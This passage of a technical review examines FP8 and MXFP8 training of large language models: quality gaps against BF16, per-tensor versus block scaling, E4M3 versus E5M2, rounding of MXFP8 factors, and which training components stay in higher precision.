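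Many developers want to run the finished model in 8 bits anyway, because that is cheaper. For them, the right comparison is with a BF16-trained model converted to FP8, and the conversion itself lowers quality. On two sets of text from outside the training data, Qiao found that switching to FP8 arithmetic degraded an FP8-trained model only a little more than half as much as a BF16-trained one, presumably because the FP8-trained model had adapted to the rounding. A developer who plans to run the model in FP8 may therefore lose no quality by training in it.

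Qiao's other tests, all in BF16, showed small differences in the same direction. The FP8-trained models had slightly higher perplexity on both outside collections and averaged 42.4% rather than 43.1% on tasks with five worked examples. The standard deviation between seeds on those tasks was over half a point, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Larger models

Recent tests of larger models have used newer ways of scaling, but most have had only one run per format. Zhang, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MOSS*, trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 22 billion tokens in BF16 and with two FP8 methods. One was COAT, an earlier method that gives small groups of activations their own scaling factors. The other was their own, MOSS, which uses groups of 32 and predicts the scaling factors for weights from the learning rate, so that the software doesn't have to search each matrix for its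 largest value at every step. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), web pages (C4) and a mixed collection (the Pile). The gaps from BF16, in nats, are in brackets:

| Test text | BF16 | COAT | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 39.59 | 40.62 (+0.026) | 40.96 (+0.034) |
| C4 | 30.59 | 30.89 (+0.010) | 30.63 (+0.001) |
| The Pile | 25.18 | 26.05 (+0.034) | 25.08 (−0.004) |

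Some of these gaps are seven times as large as those from 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that FP8 matched BF16. COAT did worse than BF16 on all three texts. MOSS did clearly worse on one, about the same on another and slightly better on the third.

One run per method is too few to show how much of this is noise. Perplexity on outside text can be far noisier than the ordinary validation loss. Among Qiao's three BF16 models, the standard deviation was 0.0009 nats on text like the training data but 0.014 on a collection of old books. On WikiText-103 it was only 0.002, so noise is not an obvious explanation for the largest MOSS gap. The models were also far from fully trained, with about three tokens per parameter. The results rule out a severe loss of quality, but a gap of 0.01 nats or more is still possible.

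Zhang and colleagues continued the MOSS run to about 144 billion tokens, and it remained stable. They lacked the resources to extend the BF16 run as far, so the gap between the two at that length is unknown.

PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* reports the largest of the recent tests. Engineers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in MXFP8 and in BF16 on 1,856 B200s, Blackwell GPUs that support MXFP8 directly. They ran each version twice, which is rare at this size. The final losses were nearly identical, with MXFP8's slightly lower, and MXFP8 training was 1.22 to 1.28 times as fast as BF16, depending on the number of GPUs.

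This is good evidence that the hardware and software work at scale, which can't be tested in simulation. But each run lasted only 2,500 steps, a tenth as many as the 7-billion-parameter model in *FP8-LM* was trained for. That covers only the start of a normal training run, so MXFP8's small lead is no reason to expect a better finished model.

The choice of scaling factors may also affect how closely FP8 follows BF16. In a comparison by NVIDIA, FP8 with a scaling factor for each block had a loss curve very similar to that of BF16, while the curve for FP8 with one factor per matrix occasionally deviated from it or fluctuated more. NVIDIA published the curves but gave no figures for the gap between FP8 and BF16.

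### Starting from a trained model

Some comparisons avoid most of the compute of pre-training by starting from an existing model. In the longest one here, *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a finished model with 1.5 billion parameters, on another 160 billion tokens, once in BF16 and once in FP8. The FP8 run used E4M3 throughout, with scaling factors for small blocks. The two loss curves overlapped, but as the previous section explained, that is only weak evidence against a small gap.

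The team then fine-tuned both models, each in its own format, and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

| Test | BF16 | FP8 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 17.91 | 18.45 | +0.54 |
| AIME 2024 | 17.50 | 17.39 | −0.11 |
| GPQA | 31.94 | 29.48 | −2.46 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.41 | 17.10 | +0.69 |

These tests are so hard for a model of this size that they would not reveal a small difference. Each year's AIME test combines two contests of 15 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The FP8 model also ran in FP8 during the tests, so its scores include the effect of rounding at test time as well as any damage from training. The same team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the 160 billion tokens, but only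 in FP8.

In a separate fine-tuning experiment in the paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 0.4 to 2.8 points higher in FP8 than in BF16 on all four tests after two rounds of fine-tuning. The paper describes this as a performance gain in smaller models. Noise is a more likely explanation, since the 7-billion-parameter version scored higher in FP8 on two tests and lower on the other two.

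Zhang and colleagues ran a better fine-tuning test, averaging three runs for each format. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and tested each on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, the models trained with MOSS scored within one point of those trained with BF16. They scored lower in seven, and the largest drop was from 89.6 to 88.6 on a test of general knowledge. Peng and colleagues also found no clear difference when they used FP8 to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations. A score based on how often a judge preferred the model's answers rose from 66.15 to 67.20, while a second score, out of ten, fell from 5.75 to 5.70.

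Fine-tuning is an easier test than pre-training. The model already has most of its abilities, and it trains on far less text, so rounding errors have less time to build up. A good result is useful to someone who wants to fine-tune in FP8, but it doesn't show that the same recipe would work for pre-training.

### What short runs cannot show

Most of these pre-training runs were short relative to the size of the model. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models in *FP8-LM* were trained on 14 and 8 tokens per parameter, and Qiao's small models on 23. By contrast, Mishra and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. A gap measured at 20 tokens per parameter may change at a hundred times as many. Some FP8 runs have trained normally for hundreds of billions of tokens before failing.

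In *Delta-Matching*, Tang, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a fault that short runs and small models can hide. They used FP8 for the matrix multiplications inside attention, which most recipes keep in 16 bits. To save time, standard attention software reuses a result from the forward pass when it computes the gradients. With FP8, the rounding differs between the two passes, so the reused result is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the gradient calculation. The error in each step is small, but it keeps pushing some parameters in the same direction.

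In a model with 569 million parameters, this caused only a modest gap, and benchmark scores barely fell. Models with 1.67 and 5.29 billion parameters followed the 16-bit baseline closely at first, but then their losses began to rise, sooner in the larger model. After 30 billion tokens, the 1.67-billion-parameter model had a validation loss of 1.90, compared with 1.42 for the baseline. Recomputing the reused quantity from the numbers in the backward pass removed the gap.

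A lower learning rate delayed the problem. Tang and colleagues also tested the faulty version while training a model to handle longer texts, a stage that uses a lower rate. The gap took about 19,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, to exceed 0.01 nats, so a 2,500-step test would have ended long before then.

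## How must values be scaled, and when is E4M3 better than E5M2?

One scaling factor per matrix is often enough, but a single very large value can cause the smallest values to round to zero. Most recent recipes avoid this by scaling each small group of values separately. E4M3 then has enough range even for gradients, and its finer steps make it the better format. With one factor per matrix, gradients usually still need E5M2.

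### The basic rule

The scaling factor should bring the largest value in the matrix to the largest value in the format. If a is the largest absolute value in the matrix and F the largest value in the format, s × a must equal F, so

s = F / a

The largest finite value, F, is 448 for E4M3 and 57,344 for E5M2. If the largest entry in a matrix is 7, the scaling factor for E4M3 is 448/7 = 64, and an entry of 0.5 becomes 32. A larger factor would push the largest entry out of range, while a smaller one would leave the top of the range unused and round more small entries to zero.

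The GPU multiplies the scaled matrices and then removes both factors:

Y = (s_X X)(s_W W)ᵀ / (s_X s_W)

Each scaling factor is the same for a whole matrix, so it can be moved outside the sums. Each entry of Y then needs only one division, which takes little computation compared with the thousands of multiplications needed to compute that entry.

Training in FP16 needed only one scaling factor for the whole network, but FP8 has too little range for that. Micikevicius and colleagues showed this by running a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model in E4M3 with the same power-of-two shift for every matrix. When they converted only the inputs to matrix multiplications, several shifts matched the BF16 perplexity of 10.19. When they also converted the values that pass around each layer and rejoin its output, no single shift was good enough, and the format's standard setting gave a perplexity of 12.59.

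### What an outlier does

If a matrix has one value of 1,000 and many values of a few hundredths or thousandths, its E4M3 scaling factor is 448 / 1,000 = 0.448. An entry of 0.01 then becomes 0.00448, which is in the subnormal range, where E4M3 has only multiples of 0.00195. It rounds to 0.00391, and dividing by 0.448 gives 0.00872, an error of about 13%. An entry of 0.001 becomes 0.000448, which rounds to zero because it is less than half the smallest positive value.

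Now suppose that the small entries belong to a group without the outlier, in which the largest value is 0.05. With its own factor of 448 / 0.05 = 8,960, the group keeps both entries almost intact:

| Original entry | One factor for the matrix (0.448) | Separate factor for the group (8,960) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00872 (error 13%) | 0.00982 (error 1.8%) |
| 0.001 | 0 (error 100%) | 0.001004 (error 0.4%) |

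The outlier still harms small values in its own group, but no others.

Only an extreme outlier reduces the accuracy of the other values, because the steps of a floating-point format shrink with the numbers. E4M3's largest value is 28,672 times its smallest normal one, so every entry larger than 1/28,672 of the maximum keeps the format's full relative accuracy. Only entries below about 1/459,000 of the maximum become zero. Evenly spaced 8-bit integers are far more sensitive to outliers, because anything below 1/254 of the maximum becomes zero.

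E5M2 is even less sensitive to outliers, because it keeps full accuracy for values down to about one part in 940 million of the largest. Even with the outlier of 1,000 and one factor for the whole matrix, the two entries would be stored as 0.0109 and 0.00095 after scaling back. Their errors of 9% and 5% are smaller than the 13% and 100% for E4M3 with a single factor, but larger than the errors for E4M3 when the group has its own factor.

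### One factor per matrix

The usual methods differ in how many values share a factor and in where that factor comes from:

| Method | Values that share a factor | Failure it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed per-tensor scaling | the whole matrix | values that miss the format's range altogether | clips values after a sudden rise |
| Current per-tensor scaling | the whole matrix | clipping after a sudden rise | an outlier affects the whole matrix |
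| DeepSeek-V3's block scaling | 128 activations or 16,384 weights | damage outside the outlier's block | extra work on Hopper chips |
| MXFP8 | 32 | damage outside the outlier's group of 32 | only powers of two as factors |

Delayed scaling takes the maximum from earlier steps. To apply the basic rule directly, the GPU has to read the matrix once to find the largest value and again to convert it. These reads take up most of the conversion time. As NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* explains, a stored history of maxima makes the first read unnecessary. The factor is

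s = F / (2^m × H)

where H is the largest value in the history and m is an optional safety margin. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) used a history of 1,024 steps and no margin.

The method fails when past values poorly predict current ones. If the largest value in the history is 10, the E4M3 factor is 44.8. A new value of 25 then becomes 1,120, which the conversion clips to 448. The 25 comes back as 10, as does every value between 10 and 25. A margin of m = 1 would leave room for values up to 20 but lose one binade at the bottom of the range. The opposite error, a factor that is too small, lasts longer. If the matrix contains a value of 1,000 in a single step, the factor stays at 0.448 and small values are stored less accurately until that step drops out of the history, about a thousand steps later.

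In FP16 training, software usually responds to an overflow by skipping the weight update and lowering the scaling factor. Micikevicius and colleagues preferred to clip overflowing values in FP8, because its narrower range would make overflows so common that training would skip too many updates.

Current scaling measures a matrix's maximum before converting it, so no value exceeds the format's range. This requires reading the matrix twice, once to find the maximum and once to convert the values. If several GPUs hold parts of a matrix and need to exchange them in FP8, they must first find the maximum across all the parts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's library for training large models, advises against delayed scaling because of precision problems and recommends current scaling as a simple way to start using FP8.

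Scaling factors for weights can be set in advance because weights change slowly. The MOSS method of Zhang and colleagues relies on Adam, the usual optimizer, normally moving a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. If the largest weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.0003, no weight should exceed about 0.53 within 100 steps, so a scaling factor based on that limit is safe for those steps. Activations and gradients have no such limit, because they depend on the text in each batch.

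### One factor per block

None of these methods protects the rest of a matrix from an outlier. That requires more scaling factors, such as one for each row, which for activations means one per token. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) lists per-row scaling as one of three mainstream methods, along with per-tensor and block scaling. Per-row scaling keeps one token's outliers from harming other tokens, and the factors can still be applied after the sums are computed. But a large value still affects the thousands of other values in its row.

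DeepSeek-V3 therefore splits the rows as well. It divides each token's 7,168 activation values into 56 tiles of 1×128, each with its own scaling factor, so an outlier can harm at most the 127 other values in its tile. The weights get one factor for each 128×128 block. DeepSeek computes all these factors from the current values.

Finer scaling makes the multiplication more complicated. The factor now changes along the row, so it can no longer come outside the whole sum. The GPU has to add up each stretch of 128 products separately:

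Y_ij = Σ_b [ P_ijb / (s_ib × t_jb) ]

P_ijb is the sum of the scaled products in stretch b, s_ib is the factor for that tile of activations, and t_jb is the factor for that block of weights. Hopper's FP8 units can't apply these factors, so DeepSeek moves each partial sum to the chip's general-purpose cores and divides out the factors there. This is one reason block scaling gained less speed than per-tensor scaling in the first section's timings.

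Activations and weights are scaled in different shapes because the backward pass multiplies some of the same matrices in transposed form. NVIDIA's *FP8 Blockwise Scaling* explains that a square block contains the same entries after transposition, so both passes use identical rounded weights. A 1×128 tile becomes a 128×1 tile, which groups different values and can round them differently. In NVIDIA's experiments, square blocks improved stability more for weights than for activations, so activations get the finer 1×128 tiles.

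DeepSeek also tried square blocks for the gradients, which would have let the software transpose the FP8 matrix without grouping and converting the values again. The test used a mixture-of-experts model with about 16 billion parameters and 128×128 blocks for all the matrices involved in computing the activation gradients. The model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. With 1×128 tiles, DeepSeek trained a model of similar size on 1.33 trillion tokens without diverging.

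DeepSeek hypothesizes that this happens because gradients differ greatly in size between tokens. A 1×128 tile contains values from only one token, but a 128×128 block mixes 128 tokens, so large gradients from some tokens can cause small gradients from others to be lost. This hypothesis is consistent with the behaviour of E4M3, which starts to lose accuracy when one value is 28,672 times as large as another.

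Many models have trained successfully with one scaling factor for the whole matrix, which is even coarser than one per 128×128 block. The format probably explains the difference, since per-tensor recipes usually store gradients in E5M2, while DeepSeek's used E4M3 for everything. Training may work with either a coarse factor or a format with a narrow range but not with both, though DeepSeek did not report testing square blocks with E5M2.

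MXFP8 uses even smaller groups of 32 values, each sharing an 8-bit factor that must be a power of two. Zhang (2026) calculates in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* that this brings storage to 8.25 bits per value. DeepSeek's activation tiles need the same amount if each has a 32-bit factor, because each tile holds four times as many values. Blackwell chips apply the MXFP8 factors inside the multiplication instruction, so scaling the smaller groups doesn't require general-purpose cores.

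The groups have to run along the direction in which the GPU sums the products, and this direction differs between the forward and backward passes. The software therefore makes two FP8 copies of each matrix. NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* notes that the software makes both copies from the original high-precision values, because converting one FP8 copy into the other would round the values twice.

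Mishra and colleagues also credit the small groups with letting them convert the linear layers in every transformer block to MXFP8, even in their 15-trillion-token run. Some earlier recipes with one scaling factor per matrix or per row had to leave a few of the model's layers entirely in BF16. NVIDIA's Megatron Core guide now recommends DeepSeek's kind of block scaling on Hopper, where it has also been used for MiniMax-M2 and Ling 2.0, and MXFP8 as the default on Blackwell.

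### E4M3 or E5M2?

E5M2 has twice the rounding error of E4M3, so it makes sense only where E4M3 runs out of range, which rarely happens with weights and activations. Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 843 million parameters on a trillion tokens in MXFP8, and perplexity was worse when they used E5M2 for either weights or activations. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* reports one test, with MXFP8 only in the forward pass, in which E4M3 gave a lower validation loss than E5M2 at all seven model sizes, from 160 to 540 million parameters.

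The choice is less clear for gradients. Micikevicius and colleagues found that some networks trained well with only one of the two formats, while others needed both. If each matrix has a single scaling factor, the format has to cover the gradients of every token in the batch. Suppose they range from 0.01 down to 0.000000001, a ratio of ten million, or about 23 binades. E4M3 covers 17.8 binades and would lose the smallest gradients, but E5M2 covers 31.8 and would keep them all.

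With finer scaling, the format only has to cover the range within one group, because the group's scale factor in effect supplies the missing exponent bits. If no group of 32 spans more than a factor of a thousand, or 10 binades, E4M3 can represent every gradient in the matrix at the format's full precision. Once the range is sufficient, E4M3's extra mantissa bit halves the rounding error, while E5M2's extra exponent bit gains nothing. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine therefore switches its default gradient format from E5M2 to E4M3 when it scales by block.

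Mishra and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They trained MXFP8 models of two sizes on a trillion tokens each, with gradients in either format and everything else in E4M3:

| Parameters | E4M3 gradients | E5M2 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 843 million | good | about equally good |
| 8 billion | good | clearly higher perplexity |

The difference at 8 billion parameters strongly supports using E4M3 in MXFP8. Small tests can miss this problem, which didn't appear in the 843-million-parameter model. However, Mishra and colleagues published curves rather than exact gaps, and they didn't explain why the larger model was more sensitive.

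*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* gives weak evidence in the other direction. Very small networks were marginally more stable with E5M2 for the backward pass than with E4M3 throughout. These simplified networks learned to imitate another network on random inputs, so the 8-billion-parameter language model is a much better guide.

The failure of DeepSeek's square blocks and the narrower range of E4M3 both suggest that E4M3 gradients need fine scaling. The evidence therefore doesn't support using E4M3 for gradients when one scaling factor covers a whole matrix.

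### Rounding the shared factor in MXFP8

Multiplying a number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the scaling itself adds no rounding error. DeepSeek used powers of two as scaling factors for some activations because it had to regroup them from 1×128 into 128×1 tiles after they were already in 8-bit or similarly short formats.

But the ideal factor is almost never a power of two, so the software has to round it. In the MXFP8 literature, the software divides the values by the factor X before conversion, instead of multiplying them by it as in the basic rule. For a largest value of 500, the ideal X is 500 / 448 = 1.116, which has to be rounded to 1 or 2.

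The original specification, published by the Open Compute Project, in effect rounds X down:

X = 2^(⌊log₂ a⌋ − 8)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Mishra and colleagues round it up instead:

X = 2^⌈log₂(a / 448)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The results for 500 are:

| Rule | X | 500 / X | Stored in E4M3 | Value after multiplying by X | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round down | 1 | 500 | 448 (clipped) | 448 | −10.4% |
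| Round up | 2 | 250 | 256 | 512 | +2.4% |

The two rules give different factors only when the largest value in a group is in the top quarter of its binade, such as between 448 and 512 or between 0.875 and 1. If the largest values are evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale, this happens in 19% of groups. In those groups, the first rule can clip every value above seven eighths of the maximum. Clipping always makes values smaller, so its errors don't average out as ordinary rounding errors tend to.

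Rounding the scale factor up leaves as much as one binade unused at the top of the range. Zhang considers this a small loss for E4M3, which has about 18 binades, although it would matter for a 4-bit format with fewer than four. Transformer Engine follows the same principle in its 128-value block scaling, but it rounds the factor down because it multiplies by it instead of dividing.

Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 843 million parameters on 300 billion tokens and again on a trillion. In both cases, the perplexity curves showed problems with the original rounding rule, and rounding up removed them. The team suspects clipping was the cause but did not isolate its effect.

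*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) found more failures under the original rule. It covered nearly a thousand language models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained in several number formats on up to 35 billion tokens. All the BF16 runs in its main comparison converged, but in MXFP8 the loss of some of the larger models with longer runs shot up and never recovered.

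The paper traces part of the trouble to the weights of layer normalisation, a step that keeps activations at a similar size. These weights tend to be close together, so a whole group can be clipped to the same value. In the paper's example, a group begins 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904, and all five become 0.875 under the original rule.

Yet rounding X up would not have helped this group. With X doubled, the five values scale to between 226 and 232, where the nearest E4M3 values are 224 and 240. All five round to 224, which again stands for 0.875. The problem is that E4M3 has only eight steps per binade, whichever power of two is used for X.

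This may explain a result in the paper that seems to contradict NVIDIA's. One of the simplified networks trained stably in FP32 but diverged in MXFP8 after about 5,090 steps. Raising X to the next power of two, either shortly before the divergence or about 600 steps earlier, did not prevent it. Leaving the normalisation weights unconverted delayed it considerably.

The two findings are compatible because NVIDIA rounded up from the first step, and its recipe never converts normalisation weights to FP8. Rounding up removes one source of error and has little downside, so there is no good reason to keep the original rule. However, rounding up doesn't make MXFP8 training stable under all conditions.

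### Designing the model for fixed factors

All these methods adapt their scaling factors to the model. *µnit Scaling* (Narayan, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the model so that factors chosen before training are good enough. It aims to keep weights, activations and gradients at a variance of about 1, so that typical values are between −3 and 3. E4M3 represents magnitudes from 1/64 to 448 at full precision, which leaves ample room for larger and smaller values.

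In a linear layer, each output is the sum of n products of inputs and weights. If the inputs and weights are independent and have a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of n, and multiplying it by 1/√n brings the variance back to 1. A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore always uses a factor of 1/64, so the software doesn't have to search for a maximum value.

Two other parts of a transformer disturb the variance. Attention averages information from earlier tokens, which tends to make its output smaller for tokens later in the text. Narayan and colleagues correct this by moving the normalisation step from the start of each sub-layer to the end. The other problem is that a transformer keeps adding the output of each sub-layer f to its input x, so the values grow with depth. They replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

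new x = √(1 − τ) × x + √τ × f(x)

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the variance stays at 1 if x and f(x) are independent. For the large models, τ was 0.2 or 0.3.

These calculations are exact only under idealised assumptions, and the weights change during training, so the software clips any value beyond the format's maximum. The recipe uses E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which fits the pattern for coarse scaling.

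Narayan and colleagues, who worked at Databricks, trained both this design and a standard transformer in BF16 and FP8. The standard FP8 models used Transformer Engine, with scaling factors computed during training. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 31.5 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The final training losses were:

| Model size | Standard, BF16 | Standard, FP8 | µnit Scaling, BF16 | µnit Scaling, FP8 |
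|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.590 | 2.588 | 2.580 | 2.590 |
| 3 billion | 2.399 | 2.400 | 2.381 | 2.390 |
| 7 billion | 2.228 | 2.231 | 2.216 | 2.226 |
| 13 billion | 2.112 | 2.211 (failed to converge) | 2.108 | 2.119 |

µnit Scaling trained stably in FP8 at every size. Narayan and colleagues conclude that its quality equals that of higher-precision baselines, which is roughly true in comparison with the standard BF16 models. But in comparison with its own BF16 version, the FP8 loss is higher by 0.009 to 0.011 nats at all four sizes. The design does better than a standard transformer in BF16, and FP8 uses up most or all of that advantage.

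That gap is about twice those in the 2022 comparisons by Micikevicius and colleagues. The standard models of up to 7 billion parameters, which used scaling factors computed during training, had gaps of at most 0.003 nats. Fixed factors therefore seem to reduce accuracy somewhat, although each result comes from a single run. Under the scaling laws used earlier, a model trained on 260 billion tokens would need about 15% to 25% more text to make up 0.011 nats. FP8 with µnit Scaling processed 25% to 33% more tokens per second than BF16, so training on the extra text would offset much of the speed gain.

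The standard 13-billion-parameter model had frequent loss spikes in FP8 and never converged properly. Narayan and colleagues tried several values of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, but none helped. The model's benchmark scores were far worse than expected from its loss. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it scored 0.2%, while its BF16 counterpart scored 40.2%. The standard 7-billion-parameter BF16 model scored 27.3%, even though its loss was slightly higher than the failed model's.

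On average over all 16 benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard, BF16 | 56.1% |
| Standard, FP8 | 27.2% |
| µnit Scaling, BF16 | 57.8% |
| µnit Scaling, FP8 | 56.9% |

This failure shows that FP8 can work almost perfectly at 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters and then fail at 13 billion. That doesn't mean ordinary per-tensor scaling stops working at that size. The 13-billion-parameter model in *FP8-LM* trained on 100 billion tokens without diverging, and the Databricks models used a different optimizer, Lion, with settings carried over from much smaller networks.

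## Which parts of training need more than 8 bits?

The master weights and the running sums inside matrix multiplications need more than 8 bits, and nearly every recipe also keeps attention and the output layer in 16 bits. Developers can store the Adam optimizer's moment estimates in FP8 if they choose the formats carefully. Training with FP8 attention has diverged for several standard model designs, but it has worked for models redesigned to avoid outliers.

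### What five recipes leave out of FP8

"FP8 training" has always meant training only partly in FP8. The table compares five recipes: FP8-LM by Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, *Nemotron-H* (2025), the MXFP8 recipe of Mishra and colleagues, and FOG, a set of model designs from *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*. Nemotron-H is a family of NVIDIA models that replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, which need less compute. In the table, "attention" means the calculation between attention's linear layers, and "moments" are the two running averages that Adam stores for each weight.

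| Recipe | In FP8 | In higher precision |
|---|---|---|
| FP8-LM | linear layers, gradients exchanged between GPUs, Adam's first moment | master weights and Adam's second moment (both FP16) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | linear layers, most activations stored for the backward pass, activations sent to experts | embedding, output layer, attention, normalisation, expert routing, master weights and weight gradients (FP32), both moments (BF16) |
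| Nemotron-H, 56 billion parameters | linear layers | linear layers in the first four and last four layers of the network (BF16) |
| NVIDIA's MXFP8 recipe | linear layers in every block | embedding, output layer, attention, activation functions |
| FOG | linear layers, attention | output layer (BF16), optimizer data (FP32, later FP16 in the longest run) |

The right-hand column lists the exceptions that the developers single out. A part that is missing from a row is not necessarily in FP8.

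Some of these exceptions barely slow training. The embedding layer only looks up a row of numbers for each token, so it has no matrix multiplication to speed up. Normalisation and expert routing take little computing time. In routing, a small rounding error could also change which expert is chosen when two have similar scores, sending the token through different weights.

The output layer takes more computation because it scores every token in the vocabulary. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* leaves it in BF16 because it describes the layer as very sensitive to outliers. With the paper's vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, this layer accounts for roughly a fifth of the arithmetic in weight multiplications at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 7% at 8 billion. Keeping it in BF16 therefore slows small models much more than large ones.

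NVIDIA found that keeping layers at both ends of Nemotron-H in BF16 was important for stability. These make up 8 of the 56-billion-parameter model's 118 layers. In a separate experiment, NVIDIA removed one layer at a time, and the network's final activations changed most when the layer was near the beginning or end. Rounding errors in those layers probably do more damage too, although removing a layer is a far bigger disturbance than rounding its inputs. Nemotron-H used one scaling factor per matrix, whereas the MXFP8 recipe, which scales more finely, did not need to keep these layers in BF16.

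### The optimizer

Adam's first moment, m, is a running average of a weight's gradient g, and its second moment, v, is a running average of the squared gradient. With the settings in FP8-LM, each step computes

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

change in weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The formula leaves out weight decay and a correction for the first steps. If the gradient stays the same, m/√v is about 1 and the weight moves by about the learning rate.

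Storing these numbers in 8 bits reduces memory use and communication, but not arithmetic. Training usually stores 16 bytes per parameter: four each for the master weight, the gradient and the two optimizer moments. FP8-LM uses six. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this reduces the total across all GPUs from 2.8 terabytes to 1.05 terabytes.

Peng and colleagues tested how far they could go with a 125-million-parameter model. All the FP8 runs below used FP8 for the matrix multiplications and the exchange of gradients:

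| Master weights | First moment | Second moment | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 with a scaling factor | FP8 | FP16 | matched the BF16 and FP32 baselines |
| BF16 | FP8 | FP16 | slightly higher |
| FP8 | FP8 | FP16 | higher |
| FP16 with a scaling factor | FP8 | FP8 | diverged |

They published only loss curves, so "matched" could still hide a small gap.

FP8 master weights did worse because small updates round away, as in the first section's example. At the peak learning rate of 0.0006, a weight of 0.05 in E4M3 normally can't change, but a weight of 0.01 still can, because E4M3 values are closer together there. This may be why FP8 master weights raised the loss but didn't stop the model from learning. FP16 did better than BF16 because it has three more mantissa bits, and the scaling factor makes up for its narrower range.

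The second moment fails for a different reason. Squaring the gradients doubles the number of powers of two that they span, so small values are more likely to round to zero. With one scaling factor per matrix, E4M3 rounds anything below about 1/459,000 of the largest value to zero. Because v stores squares, it becomes zero for any weight whose typical gradient is less than about 1/677 of the largest. Only ε then remains in the denominator. If m is 10⁻⁶, the weight moves by 100 times the learning rate instead of roughly the learning rate itself.

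The first moment can tolerate such errors because it is in the numerator. If it rounds to zero, the weight does not change in that step. Smaller rounding errors change the length of the step by a few per cent but not its direction, which Peng and colleagues consider more important.

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, were the first to report training with both moments in FP8. They tried all four combinations of E4M3 and E5M2 on a Llama 2 model with 100 million parameters, for 20 billion tokens. Only the combination of E4M3 for the first moment and E5M2 for the second matched the baseline. With E4M3, the second moment becomes zero for gradients below 1/677 of the largest, while E5M2's wider range lowers that threshold to about 1/87,000. Using E5M2 for both moments did not match the baseline, so the first moment needs the finer steps of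 E4M3.

Fishman and colleagues then used this combination in a 7-billion-parameter run of nearly 2 trillion tokens, with master weights in FP16. Memory use fell from 63 to 44 gigabytes per chip, or about 30%, though part of the reduction came from the shorter master weights. The loss stayed close to the BF16 run's, which is much stronger evidence than the 20-billion-token test. But the run also used a modified activation function, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

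Theory also suggests that the second moment, v, is more sensitive to quantization errors than the first, m. *A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (2025) proves a convergence guarantee for Adam that requires higher precision for v than for m, because the inverse square root amplifies errors in v. In the experiment by Fishman and colleagues, however, when only 8 bits were available, v did better with more range, even with coarser rounding.

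Finer scaling changes this trade-off, as it does for gradients. *COAT* (2024) gives each small group of moments its own scaling factor. Within a group, the values of either moment span a much narrower range than E4M3 can represent. COAT therefore raises them to a power before conversion, which spreads them over more of the format, and reverses this when it reads them back. It uses a higher power for the second moment because those values span a narrower range than the first moment's.

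The optimizer's moments may need fewer than 8 bits. *Full-Stack FP4* trained a 1-billion-parameter model stably with both moments in 4-bit formats, although the second moment took just over 5 bits per value once scaling factors and group averages were included. The method mixes neighbouring values of the second moment before storing them, so that a single outlier doesn't determine the scale. Plain 4-bit storage of the second moment had more than twice the error. A suitable encoding therefore seems to matter more for the moments than extra bits. The evidence reviewed here includes no comparable result for the master weights, whose updates are too small for a coarse format.

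Gradients are also difficult to exchange between GPUs in FP8. GPUs that train copies of a model on different text have to average their gradients. With 128 GPUs, dividing each gradient by 128 before adding lowers its exponent by seven, and small values can become zero. Adding first and dividing afterwards can cause overflow. Peng and colleagues found that exchanging gradients in FP8 without correcting for these problems reduced accuracy. They therefore multiply the gradients by an adjustable factor. The software lowers this factor when more than 0.001% of the values reach the format's maximum, and otherwise raises it gradually over 1,000 steps. The GPUs also share one scaling factor for each matrix, so that they can add the 8-bit numbers directly.

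DeepSeek keeps more precision in some of the values it stores and sends. It sends activations to the experts in FP8 but returns the experts' outputs in BF16. It also stores the inputs of the linear layer that follows attention in a 12-bit format, E5M6, because the backward pass of attention also uses these values and is sensitive to errors in them.

### Adding up the products

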